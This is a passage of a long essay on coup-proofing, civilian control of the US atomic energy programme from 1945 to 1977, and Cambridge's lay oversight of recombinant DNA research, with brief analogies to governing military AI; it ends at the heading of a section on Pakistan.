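Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of losing power is 2%. If he counterbalances the army with a new guard that lowers the success rate to 30%, his risk falls as long as the yearly chance of an attempt stays below 6.7%. If the guard doubled the chance of an attempt to 8%, his risk would rise to 2.4%. Counterbalancing can therefore make coups less likely to succeed and still increase the ruler's risk of losing power.

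Timing probably matters as well. Officers have the most to lose while a ruler is still building the rival force, and their best chance to stop him is before it can fight. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to divide their forces when the army might retaliate, partly by looking at what happens after failed coups. A ruler who has just defeated a plot may be able to make changes to his army that would have been too dangerous before the plot.

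An independent check on De Bruin's findings gives less clear results. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) uses Cline Center data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021 and follows Quinlivan in scoring each country's coup-proofing by its institutions. The average score is 1.754 in years without a coup, 1.673 in years with a failed coup and 1.719 in years with a successful one. If counterweights mainly made coup attempts fail, one would expect years with failed coups to have the highest average score, but they have the lowest.

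This is weak evidence against De Bruin, however. The scores cover only about 56% of the country-years. If the gaps are spread evenly, the difference between failed and successful coups is smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.06, so it could easily be chance. The averages also don't adjust for other differences between countries. They measure how much coup-proofing a country has, whereas De Bruin describes resentment of new coup-proofing, and a guard that provokes the army in its first year might deter it by its tenth.

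### Why a small force can matter

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats coups as *coordination games*, in which each player's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting their own comrades. Plotters who seize the broadcasting station and announce that they have already won can therefore make the announcement come true with very little shooting.

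A simple calculation shows how sharply this can tip. Suppose a commander gains 10 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 30 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by staying in barracks. He joins only if

*chance of success × 10 > chance of failure × 30*

which means that he must put the chance of success above 75%. Suppose he thinks it is 80%. If he then learns that a presidential guard will certainly fight, and lowers his estimate to 70%, he stays out. Other commanders who were counting on him now lower their own estimates, and some of them stay out too. The guard may have stopped the coup without being able to defeat a single brigade.

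*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* applies a more formal version of this idea. In a *global game*, each participant has a slightly different private estimate of how strong the regime is, and the regime falls only if enough of them attack. Each participant therefore has to guess what the others believe, knowing that they are guessing too. A small public change, such as a unit openly refusing to join, can then change many decisions at once.

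This suggests that De Bruin's and Singh's accounts are more compatible than they first appear. De Bruin finds that counterweights work by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and Singh's theory explains why resistance by a few would discourage many. It also implies that a counterweight that stays in barracks is nearly useless against a coup.

### The price of divided forces

De Bruin argues that counterbalancing changes what soldiers and police expect to gain or lose from a successful coup, and that their resistance can lead to prolonged fighting or even civil war. If the army would disband the presidential guard after winning, the guard has good reason to keep fighting after a unified army would have stopped.

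Sudan shows how bad this can be. President Omar al-Bashir relied on the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces partly to protect him from his own army, but in 2019 the two forces removed him together. In April 2023 the paramilitaries attacked the army, starting a war between the two. According to VOA, the Powell and Thyne data classify the attack as an attempted coup. A table of coup outcomes therefore counts it as one attempt, the same as a mutiny that ends within hours.

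Failed coups can damage an economy even without a war. In *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Aya and Tucker (2026) studied 308 coups between 1970 and 2023, of which 148 succeeded. Counting failed and successful coups together, they estimate that a country's economic growth is about 2.3 percentage points lower in the year of a coup, and that it loses about five points in total over the following five years. They find tentative evidence that successful coups do more damage, but a ruler who accepts more attempts in return for fewer successes still exposes the population to some economic harm.

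Divided armies also tend to fight badly against foreign enemies. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares North with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran during their war in the 1980s. Governments that feared coups promoted officers for loyalty, restricted realistic training, kept decisions at the top and discouraged units from talking to each other. These practices make it harder both to plot a coup and to run a battle. Iraq is the most persuasive case because Saddam Hussein relaxed some of the restrictions on parts of his army after serious defeats, and those parts then fought much better. The regime and population were the same, so Iraqi culture or poverty is less likely to explain the earlier failures.

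Democracies can divide commands for other reasons and with less damage, since their leaders rarely have to worry that two generals who train together are planning a coup. But the trade-off still applies to military AI. If units can't share data, the system will be harder to use for both a conspirator and a commander with a lawful and urgent order.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Rulers who fear a coup are the most likely to divide their forces, so a raw comparison can completely hide the benefit of dividing them. Suppose half of all country-years are dangerous, with a 10% chance of a coup attempt, and half are safe, with a 2% chance. Suppose also that counterbalancing halves that chance wherever a ruler uses it, and that 80% of rulers in danger use it but only 10% of the others do.

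| | Dangerous country-years | Safe country-years | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With counterbalancing | 800, risk 5% | 100, risk 1% | 41 | 4.6% |
| Without counterbalancing | 200, risk 10% | 900, risk 2% | 38 | 3.5% |

A researcher who compared only the final rates would conclude that counterbalancing causes coups, although in this example it prevents half of them. The same objection applies to De Bruin's evidence that new forces provoke attempts, because a ruler may create a guard after hearing about a plot already under way. Her case studies help because they can show what officers complained about and when. They do not remove the problem entirely, because plotters who wanted power for themselves could cite the guard as a respectable grievance.

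Statistical adjustment can also help. Aya and Tucker faced a similar problem because countries were often in trouble before their coups, with growth averaging 2.7% in the year before one, against 4.0% in the same countries' ordinary years. They used *entropy balancing*, which gives more weight to coup-free years that resemble the coup years in measurable ways and less weight to the rest. A study of counterbalancing could do the same with poverty, past coups and insurgencies, but it could not adjust for unmeasured factors such as a ruler's private suspicion of his generals.

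Applying the results to the countries that lead in AI is even harder. None of the 492 attempts took place in the United States, and few took place in other rich democracies. The estimates come mostly from poor countries, many of them autocracies. We can't tell from them whether a second armed force in Washington would deter anyone, because there are almost no comparable cases. Singh's mechanism probably applies more widely than the percentages, since soldiers anywhere would want to know what other soldiers were going to do.

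A rival armed unit is also a poor model for a civilian constituency. A presidential guard is armed, unlike a legislature or a university, and it answers to the ruler it protects. Counterbalancing usually increases that ruler's leverage over everybody else. It offers evidence that dividing one kind of power among several holders can stop one of them from taking over, but one ruler may still control them all. Statistics on coups cannot show whether giving courts or unions a say over military AI would have a similar effect.

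### When the public prefers the generals

Officers can get their way without a coup if voters would rather listen to them than to politicians. A president who overrules a popular general loses public support, and may therefore decide not to overrule him. Peter Feaver argues that civilians have the right to be wrong, but in practice that right depends on the public accepting it.

*No Right to Be Wrong* (2021), by Ronald Krebs, Robert Ralston and Aaron Rapport, reports a June 2019 survey in which Americans largely rejected the principle of civilian control. Respondents were highly deferential to military judgment about when to use force, a decision that every standard theory of civilian control reserves for civilians. They were also comfortable with senior officers joining public arguments over policy.

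The answers depended on party. Conservatives usually express more trust in the armed forces, but with Donald Trump in office Republicans were less deferential to officers than Democrats were. Democrats apparently wanted the military to check a president they disliked. Some apparent respect for military expertise is therefore a preference about who should win a particular dispute. A general who relies on this support could lose it at the next election, when the two parties might switch positions. Public deference is thus an unstable source of leverage, though it could still be strong enough to decide a dispute while it lasts.

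Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell, writing for allAfrica, cite surveys by Afrobarometer, a network that polls across Africa. In Benin, support for army rule rose from under 11% of respondents in the survey round that ended in 2013 to 19% by 2021 and about one in three by late 2025, when soldiers attempted a coup. In Madagascar, more than 60% said in 2024 that the armed forces may remove leaders who abuse power, and an elite unit removed the president the following year.

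Ben Hammou and Powell think that plotters notice such signals, along with the mild foreign reaction to recent coups. They argue that would-be imitators of a successful coup wait until the rewards look worth the risk and they have the means to act. For instance, Egypt's Free Officers took power in 1952, and the region's first successful imitation came six years later in Iraq. Among the sceptics, Singh believes that recent plotters draw more on their own countries' long histories of military intervention, and that neighbouring countries have coups at similar times because they share troubles. Two countries where opinion shifted before a coup are too few to settle this, and the polls would also have shifted if people were reacting to the same bad government that provoked the soldiers.

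The wording of these questions strongly affects what they measure. Agreeing that soldiers may remove an abusive leader is a weaker commitment than supporting army rule, since someone could agree and still want elections the next month. Questions about military AI have the same problem. A person who trusts officers to judge when to fight might still want Congress to decide which weapons may choose their own targets, or want the company that built the model to set limits on it. A poll that asked only whether people trust the military with AI would combine all of these opinions. To learn whom the public would support in a dispute, a poll would have to ask who should prevail when the president, Congress, the courts, the officers and the developers disagree, and list each as a separate answer.

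## A historical case: civilian control of atomic energy in the United States, 1945 to 1977

In 1945 and 1946, the US Congress had to decide by law who should prevail when officers, scientists and politicians disagreed about atomic energy. The army had developed it in secret, and few people outside the army's laboratories understood it. The system Congress created lasted about thirty years. Most of the important records are now public, so historians can compare what each safeguard was meant to do with how people used it.

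### The army's bill and the scientists' revolt

The army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, under General Leslie Groves. In October 1945 its supporters in Congress introduced the May–Johnson bill, which would have put all forms of atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts, as Garisto recounts in *December 1945* (2021). The army helped draft the bill, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, part of The President and the Bomb's online archive on nuclear command.

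The bill would have allowed, but not required, serving officers to sit on the commission's part-time governing board and to hold the full-time posts of administrator and deputy administrator. The source for these provisions is the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an internal Pentagon account, later declassified, by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). Because the board was part-time, two officers in the full-time posts could have run the programme from day to day.

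The scientists disagreed about the bill. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, J. Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a US government history. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, thought that military control of research had been tolerable only during the war. They especially disliked the penalties for security violations, which went up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to argue its case, according to the Nuclear Museum. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the army's secrecy rules to force a showdown.

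Their lobbying slowed the bill, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up with a parliamentary manoeuvre. President Truman then withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, introduced a substitute on 20 December 1945. Groves opposed it because, according to *The Manhattan Project*, he thought its security provisions were weak and it gave the military too small a role. He also objected to full-time commissioners, because he expected part-time posts to attract more eminent people.

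The scientists won partly because the government still needed them. The army had its bomb but needed scientists to improve it, and in peacetime they could return to their universities. The Pentagon's custody history lists their cooperation among the reasons for civilian control, along with the constitutional principle and the impression abroad. The scientists used this leverage while Congress was still writing the law, much as Forethought wants people who work on AI to secure their rights before AI can replace them.

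Not everyone who had lobbied was satisfied. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist, called the revised McMahon bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

### What the 1946 Act created

Truman signed McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 on 1 August. The act made the new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium used to make bombs) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Three other bodies would advise or watch the commission.

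| Body | Members | Main powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Five full-time civilians | Develop, make and store weapons | Had to hand weapons over if the president ordered it |
| General Advisory Committee | Nine civilians, in practice mostly scientists | Advise on scientific and technical matters | The commission could ignore it |
| Military Liaison Committee | Representatives of the armed services | See all work related to weapons, and appeal against decisions | No vote on the commission |
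| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Nine senators and nine representatives | Receive full information and write legislation | Could not run the programme itself |

The president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent, but could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. After a short initial period, one commissioner's five-year term was to end each year. A new president might therefore need up to three years to appoint a majority, unless members left early, but he could immediately choose the chairman from among the members.

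The Military Liaison Committee came from an amendment by Vandenberg, who had helped stop the army's bill but did not want to shut the army out. He said he would not accept "a single closed door" to the liaison committee or to Congress. The armed forces gained information and a right of appeal, but no veto. If the liaison committee thought the commission was harming the military's ability to do its job, it could complain to the secretaries of war and the navy, either of whom could take the matter to the president for a final decision. The Act also required an officer to head the commission's weapons division.

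The Joint Committee had exclusive jurisdiction over all bills on civilian and military nuclear matters, and it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", which gave it a right to know about plans before they were final.

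The law let the president set the rate of weapons production. Section 6 also let him order the commission to deliver whatever weapons he thought the armed forces needed for national defence. He didn't need the commission's agreement or a vote in Congress. Civilian custody of the bomb would therefore last only as long as presidents wanted it to.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device. The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October to consider whether the United States should respond with a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it. Six thought that the country should never build one, while Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the decision to depend on whether the Soviet Union would also renounce it. The committee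 nevertheless estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

The commission split three to two. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, sided with the scientists, and Lewis Strauss was one of the two who wanted the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also supported a programme, as did McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee. Truman asked Lilienthal, the secretary of state and the secretary of defence for a recommendation. All three recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal signed with great reluctance. Truman met them on 31 January 1950, for seven minutes by Lilienthal's account, and announced his decision to go ahead the same day.

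The scientists had influence only while nobody else could tell the president what was feasible. But Lawrence, Edward Teller and others were telling officials and members of Congress that a hydrogen bomb could and should be built, so the government had, in Emerson's terms, another source of expertise. Much of the committee's case was also moral and political, where its authority was weaker, because the Act asked it for scientific and technical advice. In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better design, which removed many of the technical doubts, and the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952.

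During the same months, the government was also reviewing whether to make many more atomic bombs. The commission knew how to make them, but the armed forces decided how many they needed and shared little of their reasoning. Lilienthal thought that the military's requirements were arbitrary and that the evidence available to the commission did not support them. He also came to suspect that Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence, did not intend to let the commission or the State Department take part in military planning.

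Whether the safeguards failed depends on their purpose. An elected president heard two opposed groups, each including civilians, and chose between them, which is civilian control in the ordinary sense. If the purpose was to let independent scientists stop a dangerous weapon, the Act never gave them that power. The public had little part in the decision. Many people first heard of the weapon when Senator Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the army's 1945 bill, mentioned it on television.

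### The removal of Oppenheimer, 1954

Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the commission. Strauss became the commission's chairman the next year. In November 1953 William Borden, who had until recently run the Joint Committee's staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. In December the commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, a retired general and once Groves's deputy, sent Oppenheimer a list of charges. Most concerned his ties to communist friends and relatives before and during the war, which officials had known about when they cleared him in 1947. One concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

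A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission upheld the decision four to one on 29 June, the day before his contract was due to expire. The majority cited his associations and what it called defects of character, and said it had not relied on his advice about the bomb.

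The commission had legitimate grounds for concern, because Oppenheimer admitted lying to security officers during the war about an approach made on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the procedure was badly unfair. The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed information to Strauss, and his lead lawyer lacked the clearance to hear some of the evidence. In 2022 the US secretary of energy voided the decision because the process was flawed.

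The episode exposed a weakness in any system of expert advice about secrets. The commissioners had some protection against dismissal, but their advisers needed a security clearance that the commission could take away. Without a clearance, Oppenheimer could no longer give informed advice, so his opponents did not have to refute him or remove him from a post. An outside tester who can examine an AI model only with the developer's permission is in a similar position.

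The formal institutions survived, and the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which Congress passed in August, kept the General Advisory Committee. The committee's later members knew what had happened to its first chairman, though nobody can measure how much advice they held back as a result. Civilians had made every important decision in the case, although Strauss was a reserve admiral and Nichols a former general. The rule that kept serving officers off the commission therefore did not prevent a civilian faction from using the commission against a critic.

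### Who kept the bombs

Most of what follows comes from the Pentagon's custody history, which gives the military's arguments in detail but also quotes harsh criticism of the Pentagon. The President and the Bomb points out that censors removed many figures and country names from the history. The dates and procedures are therefore clearer than the number of weapons at each place.

The commission took over the army's weapons at the end of 1946. In April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn that the United States had only about 13 atomic weapons, all unassembled, and no competent team available to assemble them. The armed services soon asked for custody, arguing that commanders needed immediate access to their weapons and that crews had to handle a weapon before they could rely on it. Nichols warned in a 1948 memorandum that dividing a function between "two masters" would cause confusion in an emergency.

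Lilienthal replied that only the president could change custody. Norris Bradbury, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, argued that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain, and that scientists needed to inspect them to improve them. James Forrestal, the first secretary of defence, took the dispute to Truman in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Truman refused to transfer the weapons, citing public policy, the link between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing system and the general world situation.

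Custody of the weapons was the commission's clearest victory over the military, but the practical arguments for it did not last. The armed forces trained about 1,500 people to inspect and maintain the weapons. By 1950, at a storage site code-named Baker, the commission had 11 employees and the military had about 500. The commission's employees had formal authority and supervised the work, but they could not have done it without the military staff. The next year, one commissioner called the commission's custody "an empty concept".

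The Korean War then changed what presidents wanted. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, so Truman could send the other parts abroad while the commission kept the core.

| Year | What the armed forces received | What the commission kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Nothing, after Truman's refusal | Every weapon |
| 1950 | Non-nuclear parts for bases abroad and aircraft carriers | Every nuclear core |
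| 1951 | A small number of cores, sent to Guam | Nearly all the cores |
| 1953 | Cores to match parts already on ships and at sites under full US control | The rest of the cores |
| 1955–56 | More complete weapons | All weapons above 600 kilotons, even at military bases |
| 1959 | All weapons stationed with the forces, about 82% of the stockpile | A reserve |
| 1967 | The rest | Nothing |

Gordon Dean, who followed Lilienthal as chairman, had expected to give Truman his views before any nuclear cores moved. In 1951 he somehow found out that the Joint Chiefs had asked for some, and telephoned the White House. Truman had already decided to approve the request when he saw Dean on 6 April, and the law gave Dean no right to be heard earlier.

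The rule for the largest weapons shows how a safeguard can remain in force after it stops serving its purpose. Eisenhower left weapons above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, in the commission's custody. At first its civilian employees guarded them on air bases and ships. Keeping civilians at sea proved impractical, so from 1956 the commission appointed the commanding officers as its custodians. A ship's captain then both held the weapons for the commission and commanded the crew that might use them.

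The need to hand weapons over quickly weakened civilian custody further. A practice alert in June 1955 showed serious delays in the handover. From May 1956, any of several senior commanders could declare a defence emergency, and the commission's remaining finished weapons would then pass to the armed forces automatically, without a specific decision by the president. Eisenhower also gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. In 1960 a new agreement moved the decision to transfer the weapons up to the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority, and required a code word to prove the order was real.

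The commission showed some independence once more in February 1961, when it delayed a large transfer that Eisenhower had approved four days before he left office so that the new president, John F. Kennedy, could review it. Some commissioners were worried again, among other things, that these transfers were eroding civilian control. Kennedy approved most of the plan in May but held back additional weapons meant for allied forces. The delay did little damage to military readiness, apart from plans for strategic war, because weapons production was already behind schedule. The delay worked because Kennedy was willing to listen, and the commission could not have held out against him if he had not been.

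By 1966 the commission held only about 6% of the stockpile, and its chairman proposed giving up that share, which would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. President Johnson agreed in February 1967, ending a two-decade dispute with almost no opposition.

### Locks in place of custodians

Sharing weapons with allies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) created a harder problem, because American law did not allow foreign governments to possess US nuclear weapons. The Pentagon and the State Department said the weapons remained in American "custody", a word the Atomic Energy Act did not contain. NATO's headquarters defined custody as enough control over a weapon that taking it without permission would require force, but did not specify how much.

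By 1960, allied aircraft stood ready to take off within 15 minutes with complete American bombs attached. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, thought this arrangement was already joint custody and required a new law. Representative Chet Holifield thought the United States lost custody when the aircraft took off. The two departments thought it kept custody throughout. As Tsebelis would predict, the vague wording favoured the officials who applied it.

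Holifield led a group from the Joint Committee to inspect the weapons in Europe that autumn. In its report, the group accused the Pentagon of breaking both the spirit and the letter of the law, partly because the Pentagon had not promptly told the committee about the alert aircraft. The group also recommended a *permissive action link*, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The lock is meant to keep the weapon useless even to intruders who get past the guards, unless they have the code or enough time and skill to bypass it.

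According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a mentally ill person might try to fire one. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, prepared several options with costs and dates, and Kennedy chose one of the broadest. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those meant for American forces, so it restrained American commanders as well as allied ones.

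Carrying out the memorandum required extra money for the commission, which gave Congress a say. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy kept pressing the issue and called the Pentagon, the State Department and the commission to hearings. In March 1963 the government gave the locks the highest national priority, according to The President and the Bomb's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*. But the order covered only weapons in NATO commands. That August the Pentagon postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman, the long-range missile based in the United States, pending a feasibility study (The President and the Bomb's *Permissive Link for Minuteman*).

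The Pentagon's own historians wrote that their department had "won its battle for custody" but would soon "lose the war for control". They thought the Joint Committee's report might have been decisive. Their judgement is persuasive because it credits one of the department's fiercest critics. But Kennedy's advisers were already worried about unauthorised use and might have reached the same conclusion without the report.

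A civilian custodian could question a strange order, delay it or warn someone outside the armed forces, whereas a permissive action link unlocks a weapon for anyone who enters the right code. The links made it harder for a colonel or an ally to use a weapon without the president's permission, but they gave no protection against the president. The proposed AI chips that need a licence could offer more protection if approval were divided among several independent people.

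### Had civilian control eroded?

Holifield told Congress in 1960 that civilian control was eroding, partly through surrender to steady military pressure. The next year Roswell Gilpatrick, the deputy secretary of defence, told Kennedy that moving weapons to his department did not erode civilian control. The two men disagreed about what civilian control requires. Since 1947 the armed forces had answered to a civilian secretary of defence, who could not have been a regular officer on active duty within the previous ten years. Gilpatrick thought that was enough. Holifield wanted a separate civilian agency to share control and Congress to be kept informed.

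Gilpatrick was right in the narrow sense that presidents had approved each major transfer, but the transfers still left control of the weapons less dispersed. By 1967 the armed forces could obtain a bomb without the cooperation of an organisation outside their own department, which they could not do in 1948. Peter Feaver's history of custody, *Guarding the guardians*, calls the original policy *assertive control*, meaning that civilians directly control what the military does rather than simply trusting officers to follow general instructions.

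Technology explains much of the change. The early division of parts depended on being able to keep the core in a separate building. Later weapons had the core sealed inside, and missiles had to be ready within minutes. The number of weapons grew from about 13 to thousands at hundreds of sites, more than a small civilian agency could guard without military help. These pressures would have strained any arrangement, but the law made it easy to give in to them. If section 6 had required the Joint Committee's consent, presidents would probably have moved the weapons anyway, though perhaps more slowly and with conditions.

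Madison's idea that officials need personal motives to defend their powers fits both the commission and the Joint Committee rather well. Custody gave the commission work and expense but very little influence, so by the 1960s the commission had no reason to defend it. Members of the Joint Committee, by contrast, owed much of their importance to the information they received, and they protested when the Pentagon withheld it.

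No general tried to take control of the bomb from the elected government during these years. This is only weak evidence that the commission prevented such an attempt, because American officers had no tradition of seizing power.

### The end of the commission and its watchdog

Civilian nuclear power led to the commission's downfall. The 1954 Act let private companies build reactors, and the commission had to promote the new industry as well as license and regulate it. Strict safety rules could therefore slow the growth that the commission was supposed to encourage. In 1971 a federal court found that the commission had failed to apply a new environmental law properly when licensing reactors. The court could intervene because a citizens' group had sued, and suing over a secret weapons programme would have been much harder.

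Congress separated the regulation of atomic energy from its development in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety. A second agency took over research and weapons production, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. One reason for the change was the conflict of interest between regulation and development. Another was the oil crisis of 1973, which had persuaded many politicians that the country needed one agency for all kinds of energy research.

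In January 1977 the House of Representatives took away the Joint Committee's power over legislation and divided the work among several committees. Congress abolished the Joint Committee later that year. Critics charged that it had become an ally of the programme it was supposed to watch. It had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb and pressed for faster construction of reactors. Its members gained status from the programme's success, and because of secrecy, few outsiders could check what they said about it. The committee also removed one of the divisions that Madison had valued, because the House and the Senate received the same advice from the same 18 people, with no rival committee to contradict it.

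The charge that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was captured is right about nuclear power but too simple for weapons, because the committee also wrote the fiercest official criticism of how the Pentagon handled bombs in Europe. It was loyal to atomic energy and to the Atomic Energy Commission, so it confronted generals who threatened civilian custody but was lenient with engineers who wanted to build more. An AI oversight body could similarly be independent of the armed forces but too close to developers, if its members distrusted the first group and admired the second.

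Dividing the committee's work also had a drawback, because no successor had the same combination of expertise, information and legal power. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission wanted stronger congressional oversight of intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service, one option it recommended was a new joint committee modelled on the atomic energy committee, which Congress had abolished in 1977.

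## Three further historical cases: gene-splicing research, Pakistan's nuclear programme and the internet's root key

The history of American atomic energy covers one country, one kind of weapon and an army with no tradition of seizing power. Three other cases differ on these points. In the 1970s university biologists learned to splice genes, and a city council tried to control the research. In Pakistan, the head of a state laboratory sold other countries the means of making nuclear weapons. Since 2010 a non-profit organisation has shared control of the internet's most important cryptographic key with people from many countries. This section examines who held the capability in each case, how control over it was divided, what happened under strain, and what drawbacks the arrangement had.

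### Biologists write their own rules

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA joined together from different organisms. When biologists first learned to make it, nobody knew whether bacteria carrying it could spread outside the laboratory and harm people. In 1974 many biologists agreed to postpone the experiments that looked most hazardous. The next year scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with journalists and lawyers present, and discussed how the research should proceed rather than whether it should.

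The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 based largely on those discussions. The guidelines ranked laboratories by physical security, from P1 to P4, and relied on strains of bacteria that were unlikely to spread to people. The NIH committee that drafted them consisted mainly of biomedical researchers (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*), so biologists both had the knowledge and wrote the rules. The NIH could enforce the rules through its grants, but could not enforce them on companies that took no federal money.

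Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, objected to who was deciding in an open letter to the Asilomar participants. The group argued that the wider community around a laboratory had a stake in its safety and should take part in the decision.

### Laypeople judge Harvard's research

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, one of the most crowded cities in the country. It announced a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper, but the notice described the work as a renovation and did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal debate. Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the plan from a newspaper article in June 1976. In Feaver's terms, the dissenting scientists were the fire alarm, without which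 the city might not have noticed the plan.

The council could not match Harvard's expertise, but it had broad legal powers over public health. On 7 July it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Scheffler describes the moratorium as a halt to all recombinant DNA work, while Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

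It also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The city manager chose a mixture of residents as members, including clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders and a former mayor. In the City of Cambridge's letter of August 1976, he rejected some people's proposal for a board of supporters and opponents of the research with a few neutral citizens, because he expected it to set the members against one another. The board could ask for the universities' laboratory plans and seek advice from officials at every level of government. It acted rather like a jury, and wanted proof that the research was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt".

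In January 1977 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions. The council made the recommendations law the following month, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The lay members had changed several things:

- The city banned P4 research, which the NIH allowed.
- P3 laboratories had to meet conditions beyond the NIH's, and the board wanted them to monitor their researchers' health.
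- A permanent city committee oversaw the universities' own safety committees.
- The rules rested on public-health law, so the city could also apply them to companies.

The board wrote that its members had not worried, as a panel of scientists might have, about universities losing grants or researchers leaving. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, both praised the board's work in The Harvard Crimson, and Wald credited the members with educating themselves. The case is good evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical question if they have several months, access to rival experts and a council ready to act on their answer. It is weaker evidence that their answer was better than the scientists' own, because experts later came to regard recombinant DNA as safe.

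The main drawback was delay. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the city forbade experiments the NIH permitted. He had a P3 laboratory, but Harvard's researchers had to borrow space at MIT, in New York or further away until their own was ready. The city's health commissioner was unsympathetic and thought that a lack of safe organisms gave scientists a reason to create some.

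### When the controversy faded

The Cambridge system nearly disappeared even though no one tried to abolish it. By 1979 the city's oversight committee had lost so many members that its chairman warned it could no longer enforce the rules. In 1980 a company discovered that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed them.

The company was Biogen, which wanted a laboratory near Harvard and MIT and asked the city to restore the rules. Its managers preferred strict rules to uncertain ones because they were about to spend millions of dollars on the site. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to a full review of its permit every year, which might have closed the laboratory after it was built. In April 1981 the council passed a revised ordinance that required an annual inspection instead. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, had tried neighbouring Somerville, which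 had no rules. About 200 residents came to question the plan, and the city would not issue a permit. The firm then met opposition in Boston before settling in Cambridge in 1982.

Scheffler concludes that local regulation helped the industry grow. About ninety communities in the Boston area had adopted such rules by 2024. It is hard to measure how much the regulation helped, since Biogen's scientific advisers wanted to be close to MIT or Harvard whatever the rules were. Companies in California, by contrast, often moved to places where they faced less scrutiny.

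The revived committee also had a different purpose. The city manager told it not to obstruct biotechnology, and Cambridge badly needed the tax revenue. The Genetics Institute's chief executive said that before a vote on the firm's new site, Vellucci privately promised to "roast" him at the public hearing but said he wanted the company there. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of altered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president took water samples from sewers and answered officials' questions. The city could still demand answers from companies, but its need for tax revenue now gave it a reason to want reassuring ones.

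The federal government also brought in outsiders at the end of 1978. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, enlarged the NIH's advisory committee and gave seats to people with backgrounds in fields such as law, ethics and public health. Institutions also had to include outsiders on their own safety committees. The effect of these changes is harder to see than in Cambridge. The federal committee only advised, Congress never extended the federal rules to private companies, and the government relaxed them over the next few years. Most histories conclude that oversight stayed with the scientific community. Cambridge's laypeople had more influence because they made up the whole board, rather than a minority of it, and because the council could turn their advice into law.

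### A laboratory that Pakistan could not do without

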